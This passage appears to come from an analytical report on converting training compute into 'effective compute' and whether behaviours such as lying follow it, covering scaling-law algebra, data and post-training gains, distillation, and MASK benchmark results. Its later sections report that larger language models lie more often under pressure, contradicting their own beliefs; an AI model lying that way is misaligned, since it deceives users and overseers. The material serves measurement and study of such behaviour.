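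The reference model here is Llama 3.1 405B, which is at 25.6 on the log10 compute axis and 129 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 45 points higher on the ECI. Its effective compute is 10^28.6 if s is 15, and 10^31.2, about 400 times as much, if s is 8.

Even that range assumes that s stays constant far beyond the models used to measure it. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the score rose by about 11 points per OOM from 8B to 70B and by less than 5 from 70B to 405B. The scores are too uncertain to establish that returns were falling, but if they were, the old methods would have needed far more compute to match Fable 5.2.

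This brings back the uncertain efficiency multiplier, which is effective compute divided by raw compute, so any error in s also affects the multiplier. If the frontier gains 14 points a year while raw compute grows 5×, an s of 15 implies that efficiency improves 1.7× a year, and an s of 8 implies 11×.

The conversion adds no information about behaviour either. If s is constant, it stretches the axis evenly, so the order of the models and the fit of the line stay the same. Only the unit of the slope changes. A slope of 0.25 percentage points of lying per ECI point becomes 2 percentage points per effective OOM if s is 8, and 3.8 if s is 15.

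## Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

The same yearly multiplier applies to every model only if better methods shift the line relating performance to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. If the new line is steeper, large models gain more than small ones, so the multiplier depends on compute as well as the date.

### The transformer's growing advantage

The most direct test is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain implied by Ho and colleagues' rate by measuring the effects of individual inventions. They started with ablations on a transformer with just 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

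The compute savings were small. A better optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters during training) gave less than 2×, and so did moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, a newer activation function 1.17×, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 1.05×. The savings also overlapped. Four of the changes would have given about 3.4× if their effects multiplied, but undoing all four at once increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

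Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs all below 10^17. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. By contrast, undoing the later improvements to the transformer barely changed the slope of its scaling curve.

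The Chinchilla recipe also helps more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it mathematically with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice to spend most extra compute on larger models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two recipes are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, and the Chinchilla recipe is better above that.

Extending these results to the compute of later models gives very large gains over an LSTM.

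| Change | At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | At 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Changes assumed not to depend on scale | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| **Total** | **6,930×** | **21,400×** |

The first two rows make up about 90% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The dates follow a trend line for notable models, which is well below the largest training runs. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B used almost 200 times the compute given for 2025.

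These totals are also uncertain. A revised version of the paper puts the first measured gap at 7.9× instead of 6.3× and lowers the 2023 total to 3,360×, with a range of 485× to 35,860× in its sensitivity checks. The 2.6× consists mostly of a 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The researchers took that 2× figure from other papers.

Forethought cites two studies in which that gain is larger and grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the original 2023 total to about 24,000×, slightly above the 22,000× that the researchers set out to explain. It would also leave only about 1.3× that doesn't depend on scale.

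### A multiplier that changes with compute

Some algebra shows why a steeper curve is awkward for effective compute. Suppose the old and new methods follow two scaling laws with the same irreducible loss E:

old loss = E + A₀ / C^α₀

new loss = E + A₁ / C^α₁

To match a new model trained with raw compute C, the old methods need the amount of compute that makes the two losses equal. Solving for it and dividing by C gives

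multiplier = (A₀ / A₁)^(1/α₀) × C^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with compute.

This example uses invented exponents of 0.06 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one (Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.094 for their transformer), and assumes the curves cross at 10^14 FLOP. The multiplier is then the square root of C / 10^14. The table applies it to three models of different sizes, all using the new method. Their lie rates, also invented, rise by 5 points per raw OOM.

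| Raw compute (log10) | Lies | Multiplier over old method | Effective compute, old baseline (log10) | Effective compute, new baseline (log10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1,000× | 23 | 20 |
| 22 | 20% | 10,000× | 26 | 22 |
| 24 | 30% | 100,000× | 29 | 24 |
| **Slope, points per OOM** | | | **3.3** | **5.0** |

The choice of baseline changes the slope here by a third, even though both columns have the same models, lie rates and raw compute. A change of reference year under a constant multiplier would not change the slope. A slope per effective OOM therefore means little unless the analyst also names the baseline.

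The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps using the new method for years, discovers nothing, and trains each year's model with five times as much compute as the last. The multiplier grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year when measured against the old method, but stays constant when measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic example using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with growing compute. The series' efficiency improves by 63% a year measured against LSTMs and 0% against ordinary transformers, assuming the gain from mixture-of-experts is a constant 2×.

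### Counting one invention every year

Steven Byrnes builds on this result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose that the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 models and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models, and that nobody improved the algorithms in between. Byrnes argues that Ho and colleagues' method would still show a further tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 1.4× a year, because it would count the switch to transformers repeatedly as training runs grew.

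Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer, the Chinchilla correction, better data, longer context windows and reinforcement learning.

Forethought calculates that the 21,400× gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 amounts to a doubling about every seven months, close to Ho and colleagues' figure of about eight. With training compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it calculates a gain of only 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the original switch to transformers, so progress since then would look far slower at that scale.

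Ho and colleagues' regression may not make this mistake. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the regression's data include many models from after 2018, at different dates and scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no effect of date. In Byrnes's imaginary world, a regression restricted to transformers would give a steeper compute slope and a date coefficient of zero.

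But Ho and colleagues' preferred formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it can't represent a steeper curve for the newer design. Date and compute are also strongly correlated in the data, as the commenter acknowledged. Some double counting therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown.

### How far the experiments reach

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho gives the argument considerable weight. Ho's main reservation is that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude with no experiments to check them. Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate continued from 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would reach roughly 14,000×. If the advantage only doubled with each tenfold increase, it would reach about 2,400×. Small experiments can't easily rule out a slowdown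 of that size.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. Better LSTM settings at the larger sizes could narrow the gap or change its slope. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent a much worse optimiser for transformers, until more careful tuning closed most of the gap.

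The experiments also left out post-training, and the researchers relied on other people's estimates for the effect of data. Another commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that the ablations didn't cover, including the Muon optimiser, with an estimated efficiency gain of about 2×. Gundlach replied that the paper was meant to explain progress between 2012 and early 2023, and that these later methods are important but outside its scope.

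Recent progress is the hardest to explain with the scale-based account. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If gains came only from running old inventions at larger scale, they should have nearly stopped. The essay gives better data as the more likely cause.

There is also evidence of fast progress at a fixed, small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This excludes any gain from the switch to transformers, because GPT-2 was already one. Training time is a looser measure than FLOP, because software can make the same operations run faster, but those speedups would have to exceed 70× to leave a FLOP reduction of less than 10×.

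Byrnes's objection is therefore a good reason not to extend a rate fitted to 2012–2023 into later years. It has less force against estimates such as MIRI's, which include no LSTMs, so the switch to transformers can't inflate them.

### Which newer methods gain with scale

Most improvements seem to shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes constant gains as more common than better exponents, but it also reports several design changes whose advantage over a plain transformer grows with compute. One is growing a large model from a smaller one instead of training each size from scratch.

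The efficiency gains from better optimisers look close to constant across scale. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent that governs loss at large scale was between 0.029 and 0.030 for all the optimisers compared. But the efficiency multiplier depends on the ratio of the exponents, so even a ratio of 0.030 to 0.029 would change it by a factor of about 1.9 over eight orders of magnitude.

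Other methods may help less as models grow. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data improves small runs but helps less as compute increases, until it is best not to filter at all. An engineer who helped train GPT-4.5, quoted in Epoch AI's essay, said that many software innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

It is unclear whether the efficiency gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale. A model can only learn from its successes if it sometimes succeeds, so very small models may gain little from training on hard problems. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with scale, but knows of no study that measures the multiplier at different amounts of compute. The question matters a great deal for behaviour plots because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

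AI companies could probably answer much of this from their own records. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tests every change to its pretraining recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. At each size, the team calculates the efficiency multiplier over the baseline recipe. It keeps a change only if the gain is reliable across the ladder and the model stays stable and does no worse on downstream tests. The team also limits the data available to the small models, because a method that depends on plentiful fresh text might otherwise do well on the ladder and then fail in the full run. If leading developers published results from a few such ladders, they would be better evidence than any extrapolation from LSTMs.

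### Consequences for trend plots

If efficiency gains come only from running old inventions at larger scale, raw compute alone determines a model's capability. An analyst could then plot a behaviour that follows capability against raw compute, without adjusting for algorithmic progress.

The difference affects forecasts in which compute stops growing. With a constant yearly multiplier of 3×, lying in the earlier example would still rise by 1.4 points a year because of better methods. If the efficiency gains had come only from scale, the correct forecast would be no rise.

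A plot that starts in 2023 should use the methods of 2023 as its baseline. The two big changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, should not count towards the multiplier, because nearly all the models in such a plot are transformers and the correction came out in 2022. Byrnes's figure of 30% a year would lower a slope of 5 points per raw OOM only slightly, to 4.3. Better data and post-training would lower it further, and the estimates from recent models suggest that these matter a lot.

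If efficiency gains grow with scale, the analyst should also move small models less than large ones. Suppose that by 2026 efficiency has improved by 10× a year since 2023 for models trained with 10^26 FLOP, but by only 3× a year for models trained with 10^23. The large model moves from 26 to 29 on the logarithmic axis, and the small one moves from 23 to 24.4. A uniform 10× a year would put the small model at 26, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude too far to the right. If the large model lies 15 percentage points more often than the small one, the slope between them is 5 points per order of magnitude with the uniform adjustment and 3.3 with the scale-dependent one. Methods that mainly help small models would instead make the corrected line steeper.

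In practice, nobody has measured the multiplier at enough sizes to draw such an axis with confidence. But an analyst can check whether the problem is present by adding one term to the behaviour regression:

y = a + b × log10(C) + d × t + h × t × log10(C)

The coefficient h measures how the effect of compute changes over time. If newer methods help large models most and the behaviour follows capability, the behaviour should change more steeply with model size in newer families, and h should have the same sign as b. Estimating h requires several model families from different years, which few behaviour studies have.

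The little evidence on capability points the other way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every scale, but allows that they may instead raise it more at larger scales. It estimated a lower slope of capability against scale for Llama 3.1 than for the older Llama 2. Two model families from one company are too few to settle the question, but they show no sign that the slope has increased since 2023.

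## Efficiency at pretraining loss and efficiency at real tasks

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and transformers measured efficiency by pretraining loss. Most estimates from recent models use exams, coding problems or long software tasks instead. Each multiplier is calculated for a particular score, so the same model can have very different multipliers on these measures.

A multiplier is loss-based if the score is prediction error on a fixed collection of text. Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7× a year is loss-based, as are the results in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which compared versions of a small GPT-2 by their loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A multiplier is task-based if the score comes from exams or other work. MIRI's range of 16× to 60× a year is task-based and also includes post-training, which probably explains part of the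 gap between it and Ho and colleagues' rate.

A loss-based estimate can miss gains from better data. A comment on Byrnes's post, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, makes this point about Gundlach and colleagues' work. Their experiments measured loss on pretraining text, and the 22,000× estimate they were trying to explain was also based on that loss. Neither is therefore good evidence of how much improvements in data have raised performance at tasks.

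### Equal loss, unequal skills

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how loss on general text relates to loss on tasks. Task loss here means the model's prediction error on the correct answer to a question. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and found that the two losses follow a curve of the form

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E_text)^κ + E_task

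The two E terms are the lowest losses a model can reach with a given set of training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, but switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly moved it. Model size, context length and optimiser settings also had almost no effect.

The table shows three transformers with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens using roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Lower values are better throughout. HellaSwag tests whether a model can continue everyday scenes sensibly, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

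| Training text | General text, average of five sets | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, copyrighted text removed) | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The first two models have the same average loss on general text, so a loss-based comparison would put the multiplier between their training sets at 1. But the educational text is far better on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, where its multiplier would be below 1. The MMLU losses are noisy, since a slightly smaller FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 3.52 instead of 2.24, but even 3.52 is much better than C4's loss.

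The model trained on the Pile has the lowest average text loss but does worse on tasks than the FineWeb-Edu model. Its average is low partly because the Pile is one of the five test sets. On text from FineWeb-Edu, its loss is 3.32, compared with 2.90 for the model trained on that source. Even a loss-based multiplier therefore depends on which text the analyst uses to measure loss.

A better architecture lowers text loss and moves the model along the same curve, so its effective-compute multipliers for pretraining loss and for real tasks should roughly agree. Better data puts the model on a different curve, so the two multipliers can differ. However, this evidence comes from small models without post-training, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't rule out that new training methods could also shift the curve.

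### How much progress comes from data

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Millidge suspects it would beat Qwen3 at an untested task like recalling obscure forum posts from 2008.

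Spending on data fits this account. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies, at around $1 billion each. But Millidge acknowledges that the argument is based mainly on experience in the field, and allows for exceptions such as reinforcement learning and perhaps the Muon optimiser. Millidge proposed testing the argument directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

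*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks because the training data differed too much for a fair comparison by loss.

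At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 data was UltraFineWeb, which consists of text that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger web crawl.

If the two gains multiplied, the total would be about 44×. The measured improvement from changing both at once was 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. The researchers found that data and recipe contributed almost independently to benchmark scores, but that doesn't mean the two compute gains can be multiplied. Multiplying a data multiplier from one study by an architecture multiplier from another could easily overstate the total.

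Lower loss also didn't always come with better task scores here. At 10^19 FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse on the benchmarks than the older GPT-2 recipe, although it had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text. The reversal may be noise, since the newer recipe did better on the benchmarks with less compute. Models trained on the Pile also scored well below those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and research papers don't help much with simple English questions.

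It is unclear how far the 12-fold figure applies to frontier models. Filtering tends to help less as models grow, and strict filtering can mean training a large model on the same pages dozens of times, so the gain could be much smaller. But the experiment left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, two of the main things Millidge had in mind, and including them could make the gain much larger.

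Differences in training data can make an older model more efficient than newer ones. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the first version of Byrnes's post, compared Gopher (2021) with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter offered this as evidence of large efficiency gains without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on a collection with about 20 times as much book text, so data could explain the gap.

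Adjusting by 3× a year would treat the 2023 models as about nine times as efficient as Gopher, but on this task they were a tenth as efficient. The adjustment would therefore be off by a factor of about 90.

### Gains from post-training

Post-training widens the gap between the two kinds of multiplier. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems or producing output that a judge rates highly. Nothing in that process reduces the model's error at predicting ordinary web pages, and the error may even rise.

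In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to express such gains in units of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is the extra training compute that would have raised a benchmark score by as much as the new technique did. They relied on published scores and ran no experiments. Often they could give only a lower bound, by finding a bigger model that the improved one had beaten. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some factual and mathematical tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests was over 20×.

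| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9× on many benchmarks | 10× |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5× on science and technical benchmarks, over 67× on mathematics | unchanged |
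| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10× on a range of benchmarks | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and preferences) | over 3,900× on following instructions, over 130× on some other benchmarks, none on many | unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of this work, individual techniques usually gave gains equivalent to a 5× to 30× increase in training compute. The InstructGPT row is more informative than any average because one round of training, which used about 0.3% of the original compute, matched a more than 1,000-fold increase in compute on one measure and gave no gain on others. It therefore makes little sense to give such a model a single effective-compute value and plot every behaviour against it.

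Reasoning training had broader effects. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its value in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores among OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o.

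The estimate was about 9× on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Estimates on mathematics benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models mostly fell between 1× and 100×, with a central value around 10×. These early reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

The 10× is a one-off gain, so adding it for every year would be a mistake. Part of it comes from longer answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to thinking longer. An even split of 10× on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2× each.

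About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Creative writing also barely improved. The gains were largest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. These problems are over-represented among benchmarks, so the average gain across everything people use models for may be smaller than the average gain on benchmarks.

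### What the nanochat saving consists of

According to Andrej Karpathy, who built nanochat, matching GPT-2 cost $73, while the original cost OpenAI about $43,000. The comparison is based on tasks, with the two models matching on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold cost reduction over seven years into several components.

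| Component | Factor | Reduces the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No, each operation costs less |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Better optimised software | 2.5× | No, the chips run closer to their peak speed |
| Better data | 8× | Yes, on tasks |
| **Total** | **600×** | |

An efficiency multiplier counts operations, so it should include only the gains from algorithms and data. Together these give 5 × 8 = 40×, or 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× a year for the full 600×. A loss-based multiplier may also have to exclude the gain from data, at least where the new text improves performance on tasks but not prediction of a neutral collection of text. The algorithms alone give 5×, or 1.26× a year. The same pair of models thus supports yearly rates from 1.26× to 2.5×, depending on the definition.

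Byrnes offers the split as a plausible guess, but a rough check on the compute supports it. Three hours on eight H100 chips, at 40% of their peak speed, is about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The usual estimate for GPT-2 is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 56 times as much. Either number could be off by a factor of two, but the result is clearly consistent with 40× but not with 600×.

Including software optimisation would count the same improvement twice. If a company raises its chips' utilisation from 40% to 60% of peak, it can carry out 1.5 times as many operations in the same time, and its raw compute already includes them. Adding a multiplier of 1.5 would move the model right a second time. Utilisation also has a ceiling. The comment on Byrnes's first version lists large training runs from 2019 to 2025, all of which used between 30% and 55% of peak speed.

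### Compute missing from the count

Every task-based multiplier has the model's raw compute as its denominator. If that figure leaves out some of the computation that contributed to the model's performance, the multiplier is too high.

Distillation is the clearest case. Suppose a teacher model took 10^25 FLOP to train and its student took 10^23, and the student performs as well as a normally trained model that took 3 × 10^24. The multiplier is 30 if we count only the student's training, but about 0.3 if we also count the teacher's, because the pair used over three times as much compute as normal training. Synthetic data written by a larger model has the same effect. Epoch AI notes in its benchmark data that Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, implicitly includes Pro's training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that such hidden compute may heavily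 influence the relationship it finds between compute and capability.

Sometimes it is hard to say which model is the teacher. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, but V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, which was based on the older V2.5. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, and the capability gap between V3 and R1 probably understates what that training contributed.

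Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the purpose of the plot. A plot of how fast the frontier can advance must include it, because the student could not have been made without it. The answer is less clear for a plot of the student's behaviour. A student trained to imitate a teacher's replies may pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills, in which case it belongs near the teacher on the plot, no matter how much compute its own training used.

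Counting only pretraining compute leaves out a growing amount of reinforcement learning. One estimate cited in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* put the reinforcement learning for R1 at about $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. Leaving out a few percent hardly matters on a logarithmic axis, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and they seldom publish the amount. If post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, counting only pretraining makes the model look twice as efficient as it is, an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

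Hardly any published compute figure includes experiments either, so this omission is at least consistent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run, and notes that the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

The compute a model uses while answering raises the scores that task-based multipliers depend on, even though it isn't training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. A commenter on MIRI's estimate objected that later models are more likely to have reasoning training. The reply was that reasoning is algorithmic progress, but that comparing models with very different thinking times may be improper. Recording the effort setting beside each score would solve much of this problem, at least where developers let users control that setting.

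### gpt-oss-20b on a rescaled axis

These problems all affect gpt-oss-20b, the open OpenAI model whose MMLU score suggested progress of 2× to 5× a year since GPT-3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours to train on H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b almost ten times fewer. At 40% of peak speed, 210,000 hours is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, close to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23. The estimate could be twice as high if OpenAI used a faster, less precise number format. It probably excludes reinforcement learning, since the card gives the hours in its section on pretraining.

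OpenAI used this compute very differently on the two models. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters on every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. The 6ND rule therefore implies that gpt-oss-20b was trained on about 14 trillion tokens, almost 50 times as many as GPT-3.

The improvement varies more across tasks than MMLU scores suggest. The newer model scores 80.4% on MMLU at its lowest reasoning effort and 85.3% at its highest. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its score rises from 42.1% to 92.1% with the same weights. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts without web access, it answers only 6.7% of questions correctly. GPT-3 has eight times as many parameters in which to store facts, so the newer model's multiplier for factual recall could be very low.

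The position on the axis varies just as much. The estimates below are original calculations that use mid-2024 methods as the baseline, about a year before the model's release. The loss-based estimate assumes one year of progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate.

The GPQA estimates start from Epoch AI's finding that, among models from 2023 and 2024 that used more than 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 10^25.6 FLOP. At its highest effort, gpt-oss-20b scores 71.5%, or 20.5 points more, so matching it would have taken another 1.7 orders of magnitude of compute. The last estimate uses gpt-oss-20b's score of 135 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI's *gpt-oss-20b*, and the same conversion as for Claude Fable 5.2.

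| Measure | Multiplier | Position (log10) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1× | 23.5 |
| Pretraining loss, average rate | 2.7× | 23.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 300× to 700× | 26.0 to 26.4 |
| GPQA, lowest effort | about 400× | 26.1 |
| GPQA, highest effort | about 6,000× | 27.3 |

The larger numbers are not good estimates of a year of algorithmic progress. They compare an efficient small model with Llama 3.1 405B, which is unusually compute-intensive. They also extrapolate a straight line beyond the range of the models used to fit it, and they count gains from longer thinking as gains from training. The loss-based figure is an average for the date and doesn't measure this particular model's efficiency. Still, rough arithmetic alone cannot explain a gap of 3.4 orders of magnitude.

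The choice of multiplier can reverse the slope of a trend. Suppose gpt-oss-20b lied 10 points more often than Llama 3.1 405B (an invented figure). Llama is at 25.6 on the log scale because its multiplier is 1 on this baseline. The loss-based multiplier puts gpt-oss-20b 1.7 orders of magnitude below Llama, so the line between them falls by about 6 points per order of magnitude, but the high-effort GPQA multiplier puts it 1.7 orders of magnitude above Llama, so the line rises by about 6.

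### Matching the multiplier to the behaviour

For a behaviour that depends on stored knowledge, such as inventing answers about obscure people, the loss-based position is the better guide. OpenAI's two open models are almost level on AIME at high effort, at 92.1% and 95.8%. On SimpleQA, the larger model gets two and a half times as many questions right, and it answers wrongly 78.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the smaller. Plotting the smaller model as though it had been trained with 10^27 FLOP would make its poor factual recall look very strange. Ideally, the analyst would derive the multiplier from factual recall itself, since average loss on web text also measures many other things.

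A wrong answer on SimpleQA isn't necessarily a lie by MASK's definition, but a model's knowledge affects which questions it can lie about.

Other behaviours take planning, such as keeping a false story consistent through a long agentic task. For these, a multiplier from multi-step problems or long software tasks makes more sense, provided the behaviour test used the same effort setting. If the behaviour test ran at low effort, gpt-oss-20b belongs at about 26.1 on the GPQA-based axis. Placing it at 27.3 would count reasoning it didn't do in that test.

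Neither multiplier suits behaviour that developers train directly. On OpenAI's standard test of refusing disallowed requests, both gpt-oss models generally score within one or two points of o4-mini, although one had almost ten times the training compute of the other. Their similar safety training is a more likely reason for the similar scores than their size. For refusals, an analyst would learn more by comparing models with the same post-training, or by giving each post-training method its own term in the regression, than by choosing between two versions of effective compute.

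## Whether safety-relevant behaviour follows effective compute

An effective-compute axis counts a year of improved methods as extra compute. This is reasonable for exam scores, which rise with both better methods and more compute. It may be wrong for lying or flattery, because new methods include new ways of training how a model behaves. The MASK honesty benchmark can be used to check this, since it has scores for dozens of models whose size and release date are public.

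### How MASK separates lying from error

In MASK, a statement made under pressure is a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, while a false belief is only an error. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that believes the rate was 15% and states that figure under pressure is wrong but honest, while a model that believes it was 11.4% and states 5% is lying.

For yes-or-no facts, Ren and colleagues also asked two related questions to check that the model's belief was consistent. A second language model reduced each reply to a value, such as 11.4%, and a program compared the values. The researchers' hand labels for 150 cases matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

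Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, those trained with more raw compute tended to be less honest (rank correlation −0.60) but more accurate (+0.87).

### How the score flatters weak models

Evasions and missing beliefs aren't classed as lies, so they count in full towards the honesty score. Small models produce a lot of both. The table shows three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

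| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.1% | 16.0% | 68.9% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1% | 28.0% | 31.9% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.7% | 22.6% | 27.7% | 69% |

The smallest model gets an honesty score of 84.9% and the largest gets 50.3%, although the largest gave honest answers more often. Counting only the cases where a model was clearly honest or clearly lied reduces the gap from 35 points to 20, with the largest model still scoring lower.

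The same correction weakens the trend in other families too. These slopes are original calculations that use the 6ND estimate of compute.

| Family | Sizes | Lies, points per OOM | Lies as a share of clear answers, points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B to 70B | +4.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7B to 110B | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B to 405B | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | +15.8 | +9.5 |

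All eight slopes are positive, but only Qwen2.5 has more than four model sizes. The Llama 3.1 slope is positive even though lying rose from 23.7% of cases at 8B to 43.3% at 70B, then fell to 28.3% at 405B.

When Ren and colleagues dropped the cases in which a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and compute stayed negative but became weaker. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the correlation disappeared.

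The distortion is probably smaller on the later public leaderboard. Scale Labs' *MASK* acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, but reports that evasion and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of cases for the models it lists. That ten-point range can't distort the results as much as the 41-point range within Qwen2.5.

### The same models on a rescaled axis

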